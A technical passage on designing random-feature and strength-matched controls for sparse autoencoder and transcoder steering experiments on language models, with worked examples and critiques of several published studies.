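| Number of features | Changing this many features always has the effect | Layers, size of the push, whether the random features are active at all |
| Layers | Some layers are easier to disrupt than others | Size of the push, position of each feature in the computation |
| Activation size | The chosen features are simply more active | Decoder norm, how often and where the features are active |
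| Firing frequency | The intervention on the chosen features acts on more tokens | Activation size, which tokens are affected |
| Decoder norm | The chosen features add longer vectors at the same activation | Activation size, and so the length actually added |
| Token positions | The random features are silent where the experimenters measure | Activation size, effects on later tokens |
| Influence on the output | The chosen features sit at influential points in the computation | Number of features, size of the push |

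Matching only the number of features is common because it is easy. *REINS* (2026), a study of steering models towards refusing harmful requests, includes a control that zeroes the same number of randomly sampled SAE features as a comparable learned method uses. Such a control can leave most tokens unaffected. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, of which 80 are active on a typical token, and all are active equally often. Of twelve random features, an average of 0.06 would be active per token, so zeroing all twelve would change nothing on about 94% of tokens.

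If the random features match the chosen ones only in activation size or only in decoder norm, the vectors added during steering can still differ in length. Liu and Deng apparently matched only the norm.

### Drawing a control set

The following procedure matches everything in the table except influence:

1. For each chosen feature, record its layer, whether the experiment ablates or amplifies it, the tokens on which it is active, and the size of its contribution there, $z_{j,t}\lVert d_j\rVert$.
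2. Build a pool from the same dictionary. Leave out the chosen features, any others with the same label, and any that are silent at the positions under study. For an amplified feature, check this on the prompt that supplied its recorded activation.
3. For each chosen feature, list the candidates in the same layer that contribute within 10% of the same amount and are active about as often.
4. Start with the chosen feature that has the fewest candidates. Draw one at random, remove it from the pool, and go on to the next.
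5. If a feature has no candidates, widen the tolerance in steps fixed in advance, for example to 25%, and record that this happened.
6. Compare the two finished sets as wholes, then repeat from step 4 with a new random seed for each further control set.

In a swap, the ablated and amplified features need separate random draws because their multipliers differ. For CLT features, the size in step 1 has to include all of a feature's decoder directions.

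Suppose an experimenter wants to ablate 12 features, with five in layer 4, four in layer 12 and three in layer 20. The contributions below are invented. The combined length is the square root of the sum of squares, which assumes the directions are orthogonal.

| Layer | Contributions of chosen features | Contributions of random features | Combined length, chosen | Combined length, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
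| 4 | 3.0, 4.2, 5.0, 6.1, 8.0 | 3.1, 4.0, 5.3, 5.9, 8.4 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| 12 | 6.0, 9.0, 12.0, 15.0 | 6.4, 8.5, 12.6, 14.2 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| 20 | 10.0, 20.0, 55.0 | 10.5, 18.7, 31.0 | 59.4 | 37.7 |
| All | 12 features | 12 features | 64.5 | 45.3 |

Eleven of the 12 random features are within 10% of their chosen counterparts. The strongest chosen feature in layer 20 has no match even within 25%, and the nearest candidate contributes 31 instead of 55. This one mismatch makes the control set 30% shorter than the chosen set, because that feature accounts for nearly three-quarters of the chosen set's squared length.

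The experimenter could accept the nearest candidate and report the gap, but the control would then be too weak. Scaling the candidate up to 55 would correct the length but might make the feature stronger than it ever is in normal use. The cleanest solution is to drop both the unmatched feature and its candidate, then run the labelled intervention again with the remaining 11 features. The combined lengths are then 33.7 and 33.1, but the result no longer applies to the dropped feature, which may be the most important one. Running the experiment both with the scaled candidate and without the pair would show whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

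### Four control families in one study

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) documents the matching unusually well. The study examines individual MLP neurons, instead of dictionary features, in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. Zhou selected 256 neurons that respond differently to frightening and neutral photographs. Setting them to zero lowered the model's recall of frightening scenes by 12.9 percentage points, or nine of the 70 such images in the test set.

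Zhou then repeated the test with four kinds of control, drawing 20 sets of each:

| Control neurons | Upper end of the 95% range for the fall in recall |
|---|---|
| Same number, from any of the layers considered | 1.4 points |
| Same number in every layer | 2.2 points |
| Same layer, with average activation within 10% | 2.2 points |
| Selected by the same procedure after shuffling the image labels | 5.0 points |

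None of the 80 control sets came close to 12.9 points. Matching on layer and activation hardly changed the result, presumably because removing 256 neurons has little general effect in a model with 28 layers of 18,944 neurons each. Closer matching matters more when random features do a lot of damage, as in the entity swaps.

A selection procedure may favour neurons that are influential for reasons unrelated to its labels. No property in the table covers this possibility, but the shuffled-label control does. Zhou assigned the image labels at random and reran the whole selection, including the choice of how many neurons to keep. The resulting sets had the widest range, which fits the idea that selection alone finds somewhat more influential neurons, although 20 draws are too few to be sure.

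For each control, a matching report records the number of neurons, their distribution over layers, their overlap with the selected set and the mean absolute activation of both sets. This lets readers check the match, which is particularly useful because Zhou takes the nearest available neuron when none is within 10%. The report would be more useful if it also included the largest mismatch, since an average can hide a large mismatch like that of the layer 20 feature above.

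Even good reporting can't correct for matching on the wrong variable. Zhou seems to match neurons by their average activation over all the images, but the selected neurons are the ones that respond differently to frightening images. On those images, the activations of the selected and random neurons could differ by more than 10%. The vectors that the neurons write into the residual stream can also differ in length.

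The 256 neurons passed all four controls on one task but weren't important on another. Zhou mainly wanted to make the model more likely to classify earthquake-damaged buildings as unsafe. On that task, doubling the neurons and removing them each raised recall by only 2.7 points.

### Matching influence on the answer

Birardi and Paulo designed their second control to match the labelled features' influence in the attribution graphs. For each swap, they added up the influence scores of the labelled features on each side. On the target side, with $T$ as the labelled set, this budget is

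$$B = \sum_{f \in T} \mathrm{influence}(f)$$

They then ranked the features in the target's graph by influence and took the smallest number from the top that reached the budget:

$$K = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{f \in \text{top-}k} \mathrm{influence}(f) \ge B\Big\}$$

The control for the source was chosen the same way, by taking the features with the highest influence scores in the graph, whatever their labels, until their total reached that of the labelled features. Suppose ten labelled features have a total influence of 0.09, and the three highest influence scores in the graph are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Those three features replace the ten, because the first two reach only 0.08. This control ignores the labels, but it isn't random.

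| Domain | Pairs | Hit rate, influence-matched | Hit rate, labelled | Only labelled hit | Only control hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 2,450 | 4.2% | 72.8% | 1,686 | 5 |
| Books | 90 | 4.4% | 77.8% | 66 | 0 |
| Products | 90 | 1.1% | 50.0% | 44 | 0 |
| Paintings | 56 | 7.1% | 16.1% | 8 | 3 |

(For Products, Birardi and Paulo give 132 pairs, but a rate of 1.1% is impossible with 132. All the figures in that row fit 90.)

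The result for Paintings is inconclusive. The two methods differ on only 11 pairs, split 8 to 3, and a split at least that uneven would happen 23% of the time if the methods were equally good.

The labelled rates in this table are higher than those for the default swap partly because they count the best of seven combinations of feature groups for each pair, with a search over strengths. The control also had a search over strengths, but only one set of features. When Birardi and Paulo always used all three labelled groups and searched only over strengths, the labelled hit rates were 43.1% for USA, 15.6% for Books, 25.8% for Products and 11.1% for Paintings. Labelled features still do much better than the control in USA and Products, but their advantage in Books shrinks from 73 points to about 11.

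Matching the sets on influence also made them less equal in other respects. The control set had substantially fewer features, as in the example with ten features and three. Its features may have been individually weaker too. For swaps towards Facebook, Birardi and Paulo found a correlation of −0.36 between a feature's influence and its recorded activation. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the most influential features as the "loudest".

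A separate experiment addresses part of this objection. Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer "Austin" in swaps from each of the 49 other states by amplifying features from the Dallas graph. Their labelled groups succeeded for 40 states, with an average of 96.5 amplified features. The 100 most influential features succeeded for only 6, despite having more than twice the labelled groups' total influence. Using 200 features lowered the number to 1. A shortage of features therefore can't explain the control's poor performance here.

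Influence is a questionable property to match when the outcome is suppression. If the features for Indiana remove "Indianapolis" because they helped produce it, a control with the same influence on "Indianapolis" should remove it about equally often, and the matching would hide a real effect. Matching on influence is less of a problem for hit rates, since features can be influential without identifying the intended answer.

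### Shuffling the labels of the features

The Dallas experiment also included a shuffled-label control. Someone had already sorted 22 features of the Dallas graph by hand into five named groups and published them. Swaps with these groups produced "Austin" for 38 of the 49 states. Birardi and Paulo kept the 22 features but shuffled their group labels, so that a feature labelled "Austin" might be relabelled "Texas". With the same seven combinations and the same search over strengths, the shuffled groups produced "Austin" for none of the 49 states.

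Unlike Zhou, who shuffled the data and selected new neurons, they shuffled the names of features that a person had already selected. Their control therefore shows that it matters which of these features go into which group, but it can't show whether the original selection was good. In their main text, they call it only "the random control", which could suggest that they drew the features at random.

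The zero is less decisive than it looks. Birardi and Paulo don't report using more than one permutation. If they used only one, they amplified the same few features in all 49 swaps, because the swaps share a target. Shuffling also reduced the average influence of the amplified features from 0.014 to 0.004, so the groups differed in influence as well as in labels. Several permutations, restricted to groups of similar influence, would be a stronger test. The ablated features kept their correct labels throughout, so the experiment tests only the labels of the amplified features.

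### Controls that are too strong or too weak

A control is too strong if its pool still contains features that produce the effect being tested. The chosen features may then appear no better than random even if they are specific to the concept.

This happened in an earlier version of the Dallas experiment. Birardi and Paulo let the most influential features keep their group labels and tried the same seven combinations as for the labelled sets. The top 200 features then succeeded for 82% of the states, the same rate as the labelled groups. But about 90% of the 21 most influential features belonged to the labelled groups, and the combinations had used the labels to pick the right ones. When Birardi and Paulo treated the top features as one unlabelled set, the rate fell to 2%. Without this change, the comparison would have made the labels look useless.

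The paper attributes the whole difference to the labels, but the number of attempts also fell from seven combinations to one. Keeping seven attempts and filling each group with the same number of members as before, chosen at random from the top 200, would have separated the two causes.

Excluding every labelled feature also doesn't guarantee that the remaining features are irrelevant to the answer. The labelling rules leave features unlabelled if their role or name varies too much between the probe prompts, but these features may still help to produce the answer. The random sets in the main experiment may have contained many of them.

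The opposite error is to draw the random features from a pool that is inactive on the prompt, or active but unconnected with anything the experimenters measure. Almost any active feature will look special by comparison. Cho and colleagues' controls may have had this problem. Deliberately removing every candidate that affects the answer would create the same problem, because it would decide the result in advance.

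An experimenter can limit both errors by drawing two control sets of equal size. The first contains unlabelled features from the attribution graph, probably including some relevant ones. The second contains features that are active on the same tokens but fall below the graph's influence threshold. If the labelled features do better than both sets, the choice of pool doesn't matter much. If they do better than only the second, they may just be more influential than the average active feature. In either case, the experimenter should report how many control features were active, and on how many tokens, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the perturbation was harmless or never happened.

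### Random dictionaries and random models

All the controls so far use the trained model and its units unchanged. If labelled features do better than random ones from the same dictionary, the choice of features matters. This doesn't show that training the dictionary was necessary, because both sets come from it. Researchers test that by replacing the trained dictionary with a partly random one. They can also randomise the language model to test whether a measure depends on anything the model has learned.

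Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features per SAE, then used each label to judge which marked tokens really activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. When they fed the trained model random noise in place of each word's representation, the scores fell almost to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones.

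The features themselves did differ, in that those in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract. In the randomised models, they continued to respond to one or a few particular tokens. A random network's activations still carry information about the input token, so an SAE can find a feature for "Texas" even when the model's weights contain no information about Texas.

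Heap and colleagues tested labels and reconstruction, not steering. An entity swap would make no sense in their random models, because those models don't produce a correct answer to suppress. We therefore can't use their result to predict how well labels will hold up in an intervention.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the dictionary and did measure interventions. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one version they froze the decoder directions at random values, and in another the encoder weights, which largely determine what activates each feature. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

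The dictionaries were tested by using their features to edit facts. In one example, a trained mask selects which feature activations to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

| SAE version | Editing score |
|---|---|
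| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57–0.62 |

On this test, only the soft-frozen random baseline performs as well as the trained SAE, although Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match trained SAEs. The scores of the other two overstate their performance, because an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5. It would never change the intended fact but would always preserve the others. The frozen decoder scores 0.07 to 0.12 above this 0.5 baseline, compared with 0.22 to 0.24 for the trained SAE.

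The soft-frozen decoder isn't very random either. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but that lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. This is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So a feature can stay close to its starting point and still have a large learned component. The result does show that many different dictionaries can support the same edits, so a successful edit is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

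The editing test also trains a mask for each kind of edit, and with a random dictionary the mask can select from tens of thousands of directions. Label-based swaps don't use a trained mask, so these scores don't predict how well labelled features from a random dictionary would perform. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test transcoders and don't claim that their results extend to them. Someone could test this for the entity swaps by training a CLT with frozen random decoder directions, grouping its features with the same rules, and repeating both the labelled and the random swaps. If the labelled groups redirected the model about as often as those from the normal CLT, the labels would still be useful for choosing features, but the swaps would not be evidence that the model uses the trained decoder directions.

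## How can two interventions be made equally strong?

Two sets of features can match in number, layer and the size of each contribution and still push the model by different amounts, because contributions add as vectors. Suppose each set has two features, and every feature contributes a vector of length 10. If the two vectors in a set are at right angles, their sum has length 14.1. At 60 degrees it has length 17.3, and at 120 degrees only 10. An experimenter can correct for this by measuring the strength of the whole perturbation and rescaling the control to match, though the result depends on which measure of strength they use.

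### Four ways to set the scale

Let $v_t$ be the vector that the labelled intervention adds at token position $t$, and $w_t$ the vector that the control adds. The experimenter multiplies the control by a number $\lambda$. Total-norm matching gives both perturbations the same length over all positions together:

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t \lVert v_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert w_t \rVert^2}}$$

Position-by-position matching uses a separate number at each token:

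$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert v_t \rVert}{\lVert w_t \rVert}$$

Suppose the labelled intervention adds vectors of norm 6 and 8 at two positions, and the control adds vectors of norm 4 and 3. Their total Euclidean norms are 10 and 5. Matching the total norm doubles the control to 8 and 6, so its larger change is still at the first position instead of the second. Matching the norm at each position scales the control to 6 and 8.

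The other two methods match the effect on the output. With $p$ as the unperturbed next-token distribution, full-output KL matching looks for the $\lambda$ at which

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_{\lambda w}) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_{v})$$

where $q_v$ and $q_{\lambda w}$ are the distributions after the labelled intervention and the rescaled control. No formula gives this $\lambda$, so the experimenter has to search for it. Zhang and colleagues try nine values from 0 to 2, then repeatedly halve the interval that contains the solution until the KL divergence is within about 1% of its goal. If no value in the range works, the input drops out of the matched comparison.

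Answer-excluded KL matching first removes the set $A$ of answer tokens from each distribution and rescales the rest to sum to 1:

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k}{1 - p_A}, \qquad \tilde q_k = \frac{q_k}{1 - q_A} \qquad (k \notin A)$$

where $p_A$ and $q_A$ are the total probabilities of the answer tokens. The search then matches $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \tilde q)$.

Norm and KL matching can disagree because models are more sensitive to some directions than to others. For a small push at one position,

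$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\, w^{\top} F\, w$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the output distribution responds to a small change in each direction. If $w^{\top}Fw$ is four times as large for one direction as for another of equal length, the second push must be twice as long to produce the same KL divergence. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, derive what follows for a behaviour score $s$ when every push has the same KL divergence $\kappa$:

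$$\Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{w^{\top}\nabla s}{\sqrt{w^{\top}Fw}}$$

The first factor is now the same for every direction. The second measures how well the direction lines up with the behaviour, which is what we want to compare.

KL matching isn't always easy. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) studied whether models can report changes to their own activations, and wanted random perturbations that did as much damage as the chosen ones. The match succeeded in one of the eight models and overshot in a second. For the other six, Ferrara used random directions of a fixed length.

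### A comparison on grammatical agreement

Zhang and colleagues tested all four methods on two versions of the same intervention. In most tests, the model reads the start of a sentence, where a distracting noun follows a singular or plural subject, and must choose between "is" and "are". Transferring the feature difference from a sentence with a plural subject should make the model prefer "are" after a singular subject.

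The reference version uses the feature strengths from the SAE's encoder. The alternative keeps the same active features but recalculates their strengths to reconstruct the activation as closely as possible. Both versions use the same feature group and decoder directions, so their vectors differ only because of these strengths. The gap is the absolute difference between their effects on the margin between the two answers. A transfer occurs when the other answer overtakes the second sentence's original answer.

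On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the reference produced 175 transfers. The table shows how closely the alternative agreed with it.

| Strength matching | Mean gap (logits) | Transfers lost | Transfers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.213 | 3 | 9 |
| Total norm | 0.181 | 11 | 1 |
| Norm at each position | 0.134 | 10 | 2 |
| Full-output KL | 0.021 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer-excluded KL | 0.029 | 2 | 0 |

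Full-output KL matching reproduced every decision. Norm matching narrowed the average gap but didn't reduce the number of disagreements, because it turned most of the extra transfers into missing ones. The first three rows all have 12 disagreements.

The gaps are small compared with the reference's median effect, which ranged from 3.3 to 4.6 logits across five earlier sets of inputs. They matter when the two answers end up almost level. In an example about a schoolgirl and an iceberg, which Zhang and colleagues selected after seeing the results, "is" led "are" by 4.923 logits before the intervention. "Are" led by 0.233 after the reference intervention and by 0.211 under KL matching. Under total-norm matching, "is" still led by 0.034, so the transfer failed.

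A harder test shows that perturbations with equal norms can differ much more. Zhang and colleagues constructed feature strengths that turned the perturbation away from the reference direction while keeping its norm the same at every position and the reconstruction about as good. In Gemma-2-9B, KL matching succeeded on 478 of 504 inputs and reduced their mean gap from 0.752 logits to 0.028. The other 26 inputs had started with a much larger gap, 1.975 logits, so the matched results leave out the hardest cases.

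Full-output KL wasn't always the best choice. In a separate task, Gemma-2-2B had to continue a sentence about a male or female worker with "himself" or "herself". On the 24 inputs where all three methods succeeded, the mean gap was 0.012 logits with position-by-position norms, 0.047 with full-output KL and 0.085 with total norms. The original and alternative perturbations were almost parallel (cosine similarity of about 0.998) but distributed their length differently over the tokens. Matching the norm at each token therefore nearly recreated the reference, which probably explains why this method gave the smallest gap. However, it failed on 18 of the 42 eligible inputs, and the sample is too small for Zhang and colleagues to give a confidence interval.

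All these comparisons measure one intervention against another, not against a ground truth. The recalculated strengths were included only if they reconstructed the activations at least as well as the encoder's strengths, up to rounding. When the two versions disagree, the experiment does not show that the encoder's version is closer to what the model computes.

The low gaps also don't mean that full-output KL is the best method for matching a random control. Zhang and colleagues compared two readings of the same features, so it made sense to prefer the method that brought their effects closer together. But random features should have a different effect from the labelled ones if the labels are right, and a method that made the effects agree would hide the difference the control is meant to detect.

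KL matching also used more information, because it set a separate $\lambda$ for each input based on the model's output on that input. In one Gemma-2-9B test with the constructed perturbations, a single $\lambda$ chosen on other sentences reduced the mean gap only from 0.876 to 0.704 logits and widened the gap on 216 of 346 inputs. Choosing $\lambda$ separately for each input reduced the mean gap to 0.046 logits.

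### Matching KL partly matches suppression

The full output includes the token whose suppression the experiment measures. To see how much this matters, treat every token except the readout token as a single alternative. Merging tokens can't increase the KL divergence, so if the readout token's probability changes from $p$ to $q$, the full divergence is at least

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

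For a fall from 0.9 to 0.45, this is

$$0.9 \ln 2 + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.55} \approx 0.624 - 0.170 = 0.45 \text{ nats}$$

That one fall forces a KL divergence of at least 0.45 nats, whatever happens to the rest of the vocabulary.

Suppose an experimenter scales a random set to the same 0.45 nats. The readout token could stay at 0.9 only if the entire divergence came from the other 10% of the probability. The divergence within that 10% would have to be 4.5 nats, which means the typical token there became about 90 times less likely. Few perturbations would change the unlikely tokens that much without also changing the leading one. Almost any random set at this strength will therefore suppress the readout token, so observing the suppression is no longer informative. Matching also limits the suppression, since a control with a divergence of 0.45 nats cannot push the token's probability much below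 0.45. A random set that removed the answer completely at equal norm could not do so at equal KL.

This problem affects hit rates less, because the size of a change in the distribution doesn't determine which answer becomes most likely. The two invented Indianapolis swaps already had almost the same KL divergence, yet only one made "Saint" the most likely answer.

Excluding the answer tokens causes the opposite error. If the readout token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and all the others rise in proportion, the distribution over the others doesn't change, so the answer-excluded divergence is zero. A perfectly specific suppression would therefore count as having zero strength, and the experimenter would have to scale the random control down to zero to match it. In general, the more specific the labelled features are, the weaker their control becomes.

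Zhang and colleagues split the full divergence into three parts, which shows what answer exclusion leaves out:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = K_M + p_A K_A + (1-p_A) K_R$$

$K_M$ reflects the change in the total probability of the answer tokens, $K_A$ the change in how that probability is divided among the answers, and $K_R$ the change among all other tokens. Answer-excluded matching controls only $K_R$. On 40 inputs from the "himself" or "herself" task, it increased the mean gap from 0.089 to 0.139 logits even though every match succeeded. The $K_R$ term moved closer to the reference's value, but the $K_A$ term, which concerns the two answers being compared, moved further away.

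Luo and colleagues match strength on separate prompts to avoid using the tested outcome. They measure the KL divergence over 16 tokens on a set of neutral prompts, scale every direction until its divergence is between 0.09 and 0.11 nats, and then test the behaviour. This works when the experimenter adds a vector of fixed length on every prompt. It doesn't work for ordinary ablation, because a feature for Indiana is normally inactive on a neutral prompt. Equal strength on neutral prompts also doesn't guarantee equal strength on the prompts of interest.

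### Random features at equal KL

In one small check, Zhang and colleagues used KL matching to compare a group of features chosen for grammatical agreement with a single random group of six features. They weakened the chosen group until both groups had the same KL divergence. The match succeeded on 25 of 34 inputs, at a mean of about 0.00108 nats. The chosen group moved the answer margin by 0.730 logits on average, compared with 0.098 for the random group, and had the larger effect on 24 of the 25 inputs.

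This is evidence that the same amount of change in the output can have different effects on the answer, but it doesn't extend to interventions at normal strength. Neither group produced any transfers. In a separate Gemma-2-9B comparison, the unweakened agreement group had a mean KL divergence of about 0.098 nats, roughly 90 times as much. Strengthening the random group to that level would have come closer to testing the entity swaps. Zhang and colleagues also chose the agreement group for its effect on this kind of margin, which gives it an advantage like the one in the single-token studies.

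A single random group can also be unrepresentative. In a much larger experiment, Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, using the average difference between activations on contrasting examples. At matched KL, this vector moved their logit score by 4.23. None of 320 isotropic random directions moved it as far, but one in twenty moved it by at least 2.35. When they instead drew random directions from the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most, one in twenty moved it by at least 3.84. Different kinds of random direction can therefore have different effects even at equal KL.

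They also rebuilt the steering vector after randomly reversing some of the contrasting pairs. Four of the 320 resulting vectors had a larger effect than the original, but all four pointed in much the same direction as the original, with cosine similarities above 0.8. Matching strength cannot correct for a random direction that is very similar to the chosen one.

In some experiments, the choice of strength control may not change the conclusion. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.124 for steering vectors built from contrasting examples, and gains near zero for random directions, whether matched on norm or on KL over unrelated prompts. This agreement between the controls is only limited reassurance, because the effects of random directions tend to cancel on average at almost any modest strength. Suppression rates don't cancel this way, because a large push in either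 direction can remove an answer.

### Building a random set to the right length

An experimenter can also match the norm by choosing how many random features to include, without rescaling any of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, a study of chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). For each question, they recorded which SAE features were active at the answer position when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first. In the direct run, they then removed the features that were active both times and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

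The control draws on features active only in the direct run. Wang and colleagues added these in random order until the length of their combined contribution was close enough to that of the shared features. With $S$ as the shared set, $R$ as the random set and $\tau$ as the tolerance, the stopping rule is

$$\Big|\, \lVert D\,a_R \rVert - \lVert D\,a_S \rVert \,\Big| \le \tau\, \lVert D\,a_S \rVert$$

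where $D\,a_R$ is the sum of the random features' contributions. Suppose the shared features have a combined length of 10, the tolerance is 10%, and the random features contribute 5, 6, 4 and 5 at right angles to one another. The combined length grows from 5 to 7.8, 8.8 and 10.1, so the fourth feature completes the set. Every feature is active and keeps its natural strength, which avoids two weaknesses of the controls described earlier. But the method can fail if the next feature overshoots the range or the supply runs out.

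The table shows the results for ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The feature counts are averages over layers.

| Model | Fall in answer probability, shared features | Fall, norm-matched random features | Shared features | Features available for the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 | 0.14 | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | 0.07 | 52.8 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79 | 0.07 | 48.1 | 51.9 |
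| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47 | 0.08 | 38.2 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.17 | 13.5 | 5.2 |

Wang and colleagues describe the effects of their random controls as close to zero, but in Llama the random features had nearly half the effect of the shared ones. The larger gaps in the other models are evidence for the shared features only if the two sets had similar lengths, which is doubtful. In Llama, about five random features had to match the combined length of more than 13 shared ones. There were fewer features available as controls than shared features in 12 of the 20 combinations of five models and four datasets.

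The leftover features were probably weaker individually, too. When Wang and colleagues removed the same number of features but chose the most active ones, the answer's probability fell by about as much as when they removed the shared set, which suggests that the shared set already contained many of the strongest features. A random set matched to the shared set in length would then need more features than one matched in number, and should usually do more damage. Instead, it did less damage in 16 of the 20 combinations, though often only slightly. Some of the norm-matched sets may therefore have fallen short of their intended length, in which case part of the difference between shared and random features is still a difference in size. Publishing the length that each random set reached would show whether this happened, and the experimenters could then leave out the questions on which the features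 ran out.

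## How should the search over intervention strength treat the random control?

Matching sets the strength of the control relative to the labelled intervention, but the experimenter still has to choose the labelled intervention's strength. When a swap failed at the default multiplier, Birardi and Paulo tried about a dozen other multipliers and counted the swap as a hit if any of them worked. Each extra try is another chance to succeed by luck, so the comparison is fair only if the random sets get the same extra tries.

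### Why one multiplier isn't enough

In this invented example, each unit of $M$ raises the target answer's logit by 2 and an irrelevant word's logit by 3, and leaves the source answer's logit unchanged.

| $M$ | Source answer | Target answer | Irrelevant word | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 | −4 | Source answer |
| 1.5 | 9 | 5 | 0.5 | Source answer |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 8 | Target answer |
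| 10 | 9 | 22 | 26 | Irrelevant word |
| 20 | 9 | 42 | 56 | Irrelevant word |

The target leads only when $M$ is between 3.5 and 6. An experimenter who tested only $M = 20$ would conclude that the features don't encode the target.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, show that this pattern is general in a simplified model. If steering at strength $\alpha$ adds $\alpha m_k$ to the logit of each token $k$, then

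$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_t(\alpha) = m_t - \sum_k p_k(\alpha)\, m_k$$

The sum is the average of $m$ over the model's current predictions. It grows with $\alpha$, because steering moves probability towards tokens with a large $m$. A token therefore becomes more likely while its $m$ is above the average, and less likely after the average has passed it. Only the tokens with the highest $m$ keep becoming more likely. A token's peak also depends on the prompt, which determines the starting probabilities.

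Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in eleven language models. They steered with the average difference between activations on two sets of texts, so their results apply only loosely to a swap of hundreds of features.

The right strength also depends on the dictionary. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) applies one steering protocol for poetry to several open CLTs. The intended redirection reached a probability of 0.48 to 0.85 with some of them but never exceeded 0.000005 with others.

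The number of features doesn't predict the right strength either. In Birardi and Paulo's Dallas experiment, the ten most influential features succeeded only at a multiplier of 20, and the top 200 only at about 4. But the hand-sorted groups, which amplified four features on average, had a median winning multiplier of 2.

### The search, step by step

The search changes only the amplification multiplier. The ablation multiplier stays at −2. For each swap that missed at the default of 20:

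1. Try multipliers of 0.1, 0.25, 0.6, 1.5, 4, 10 and 20 in that order, and stop at the first hit.
2. If none hits, calculate the KL divergence from the unperturbed output at each of these values and find the interval in which it rises most steeply.
3. Try six more values inside that interval by repeated halving, and accept a hit at any of them.

For example, the swap from Ohio to Oklahoma produced "AddTagHelper" at the default strength. At 0.1 and 0.25, the Oklahoma features receive about 1% of their default push or less, while the Ohio features are still fully reversed. Birardi and Paulo report that this swap succeeds at 5, which isn't on the list of strengths. If 4 is close enough to work, the search stops there, before reaching 10.

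If multipliers of 4 and 10 both miss, the result depends on where KL divergence rises most steeply. If that is between 4 and 10, the search tries 7 and, if it keeps taking the lower half, then 5.5 and 4.75, which are close to the value that works. If it is between 10 and 20, all six refinements are above 10 and the search fails. The method relies on successful multipliers lying near a sudden rise in KL. Birardi and Paulo describe such a rise, but they also report that KL is nearly linear between 5 and 20 for most of the pairs they measured. A straight line has no steepest interval, so the method can only work as intended if the sudden rise usually comes below 5.

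Overshoot was common when the target was Oklahoma. Lowering the multiplier to 5 turned 37 of 42 swaps from misses into hits, with outputs such as "Oklahoma City, and Tulsa is Oklahoma". However, the typical output at a multiplier of 20 was a garbled token followed by "Oklahoma, is Tulsa". Under the scoring rule in the appendix, any whole content word of the target answer counts as a hit, so "Oklahoma" should already have counted for Oklahoma City. Either the experimenters excluded that word or scored these swaps under a stricter rule.

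### Where the winning multipliers were

Birardi and Paulo report two clusters of winning multipliers, near 2.4 (47% of the labelled hits) and near 6.9 (40%). The clusters are probably an artefact of the search, although Birardi and Paulo interpret them as two different steering strengths that recover most of the swaps.

The first phase found 93% of the new hits, yet neither 2.4 nor 6.9 is on its published list. Both would be on a list of six values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 20 (0.1, 0.29, 0.83, 2.40, 6.93 and 20). The Dallas results also include a winning multiplier of 4.08, exactly where the first refinement between 2.40 and 6.93 would fall on that scale. If the code used this list, a swap that works at every multiplier from 2 to 8 would be recorded at 2.4, because the search starts low and stops at the first hit. The clusters would then show only that useful multipliers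 are often well below 20.

Multipliers of 50 or more turned none of the near-misses into hits, and amplifying fewer features didn't help either. In swaps towards Facebook, Birardi and Paulo amplified the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features, or all 67, at multipliers from 20 to 200. Only the full set produced any hits. They didn't test multipliers below 20 here, so some of the smaller sets might have worked at a lower multiplier.

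### A veto based on KL divergence

KL divergence can also indicate which strengths aren't worth trying. Birardi and Paulo found no hits at 12 nats or more, so they propose lowering the multiplier whenever the default exceeds that limit. With a linear fit $\mathrm{KL} \approx aM + b$, the limit corresponds to

$$M_{\text{crit}} = \frac{12 - b}{a}$$

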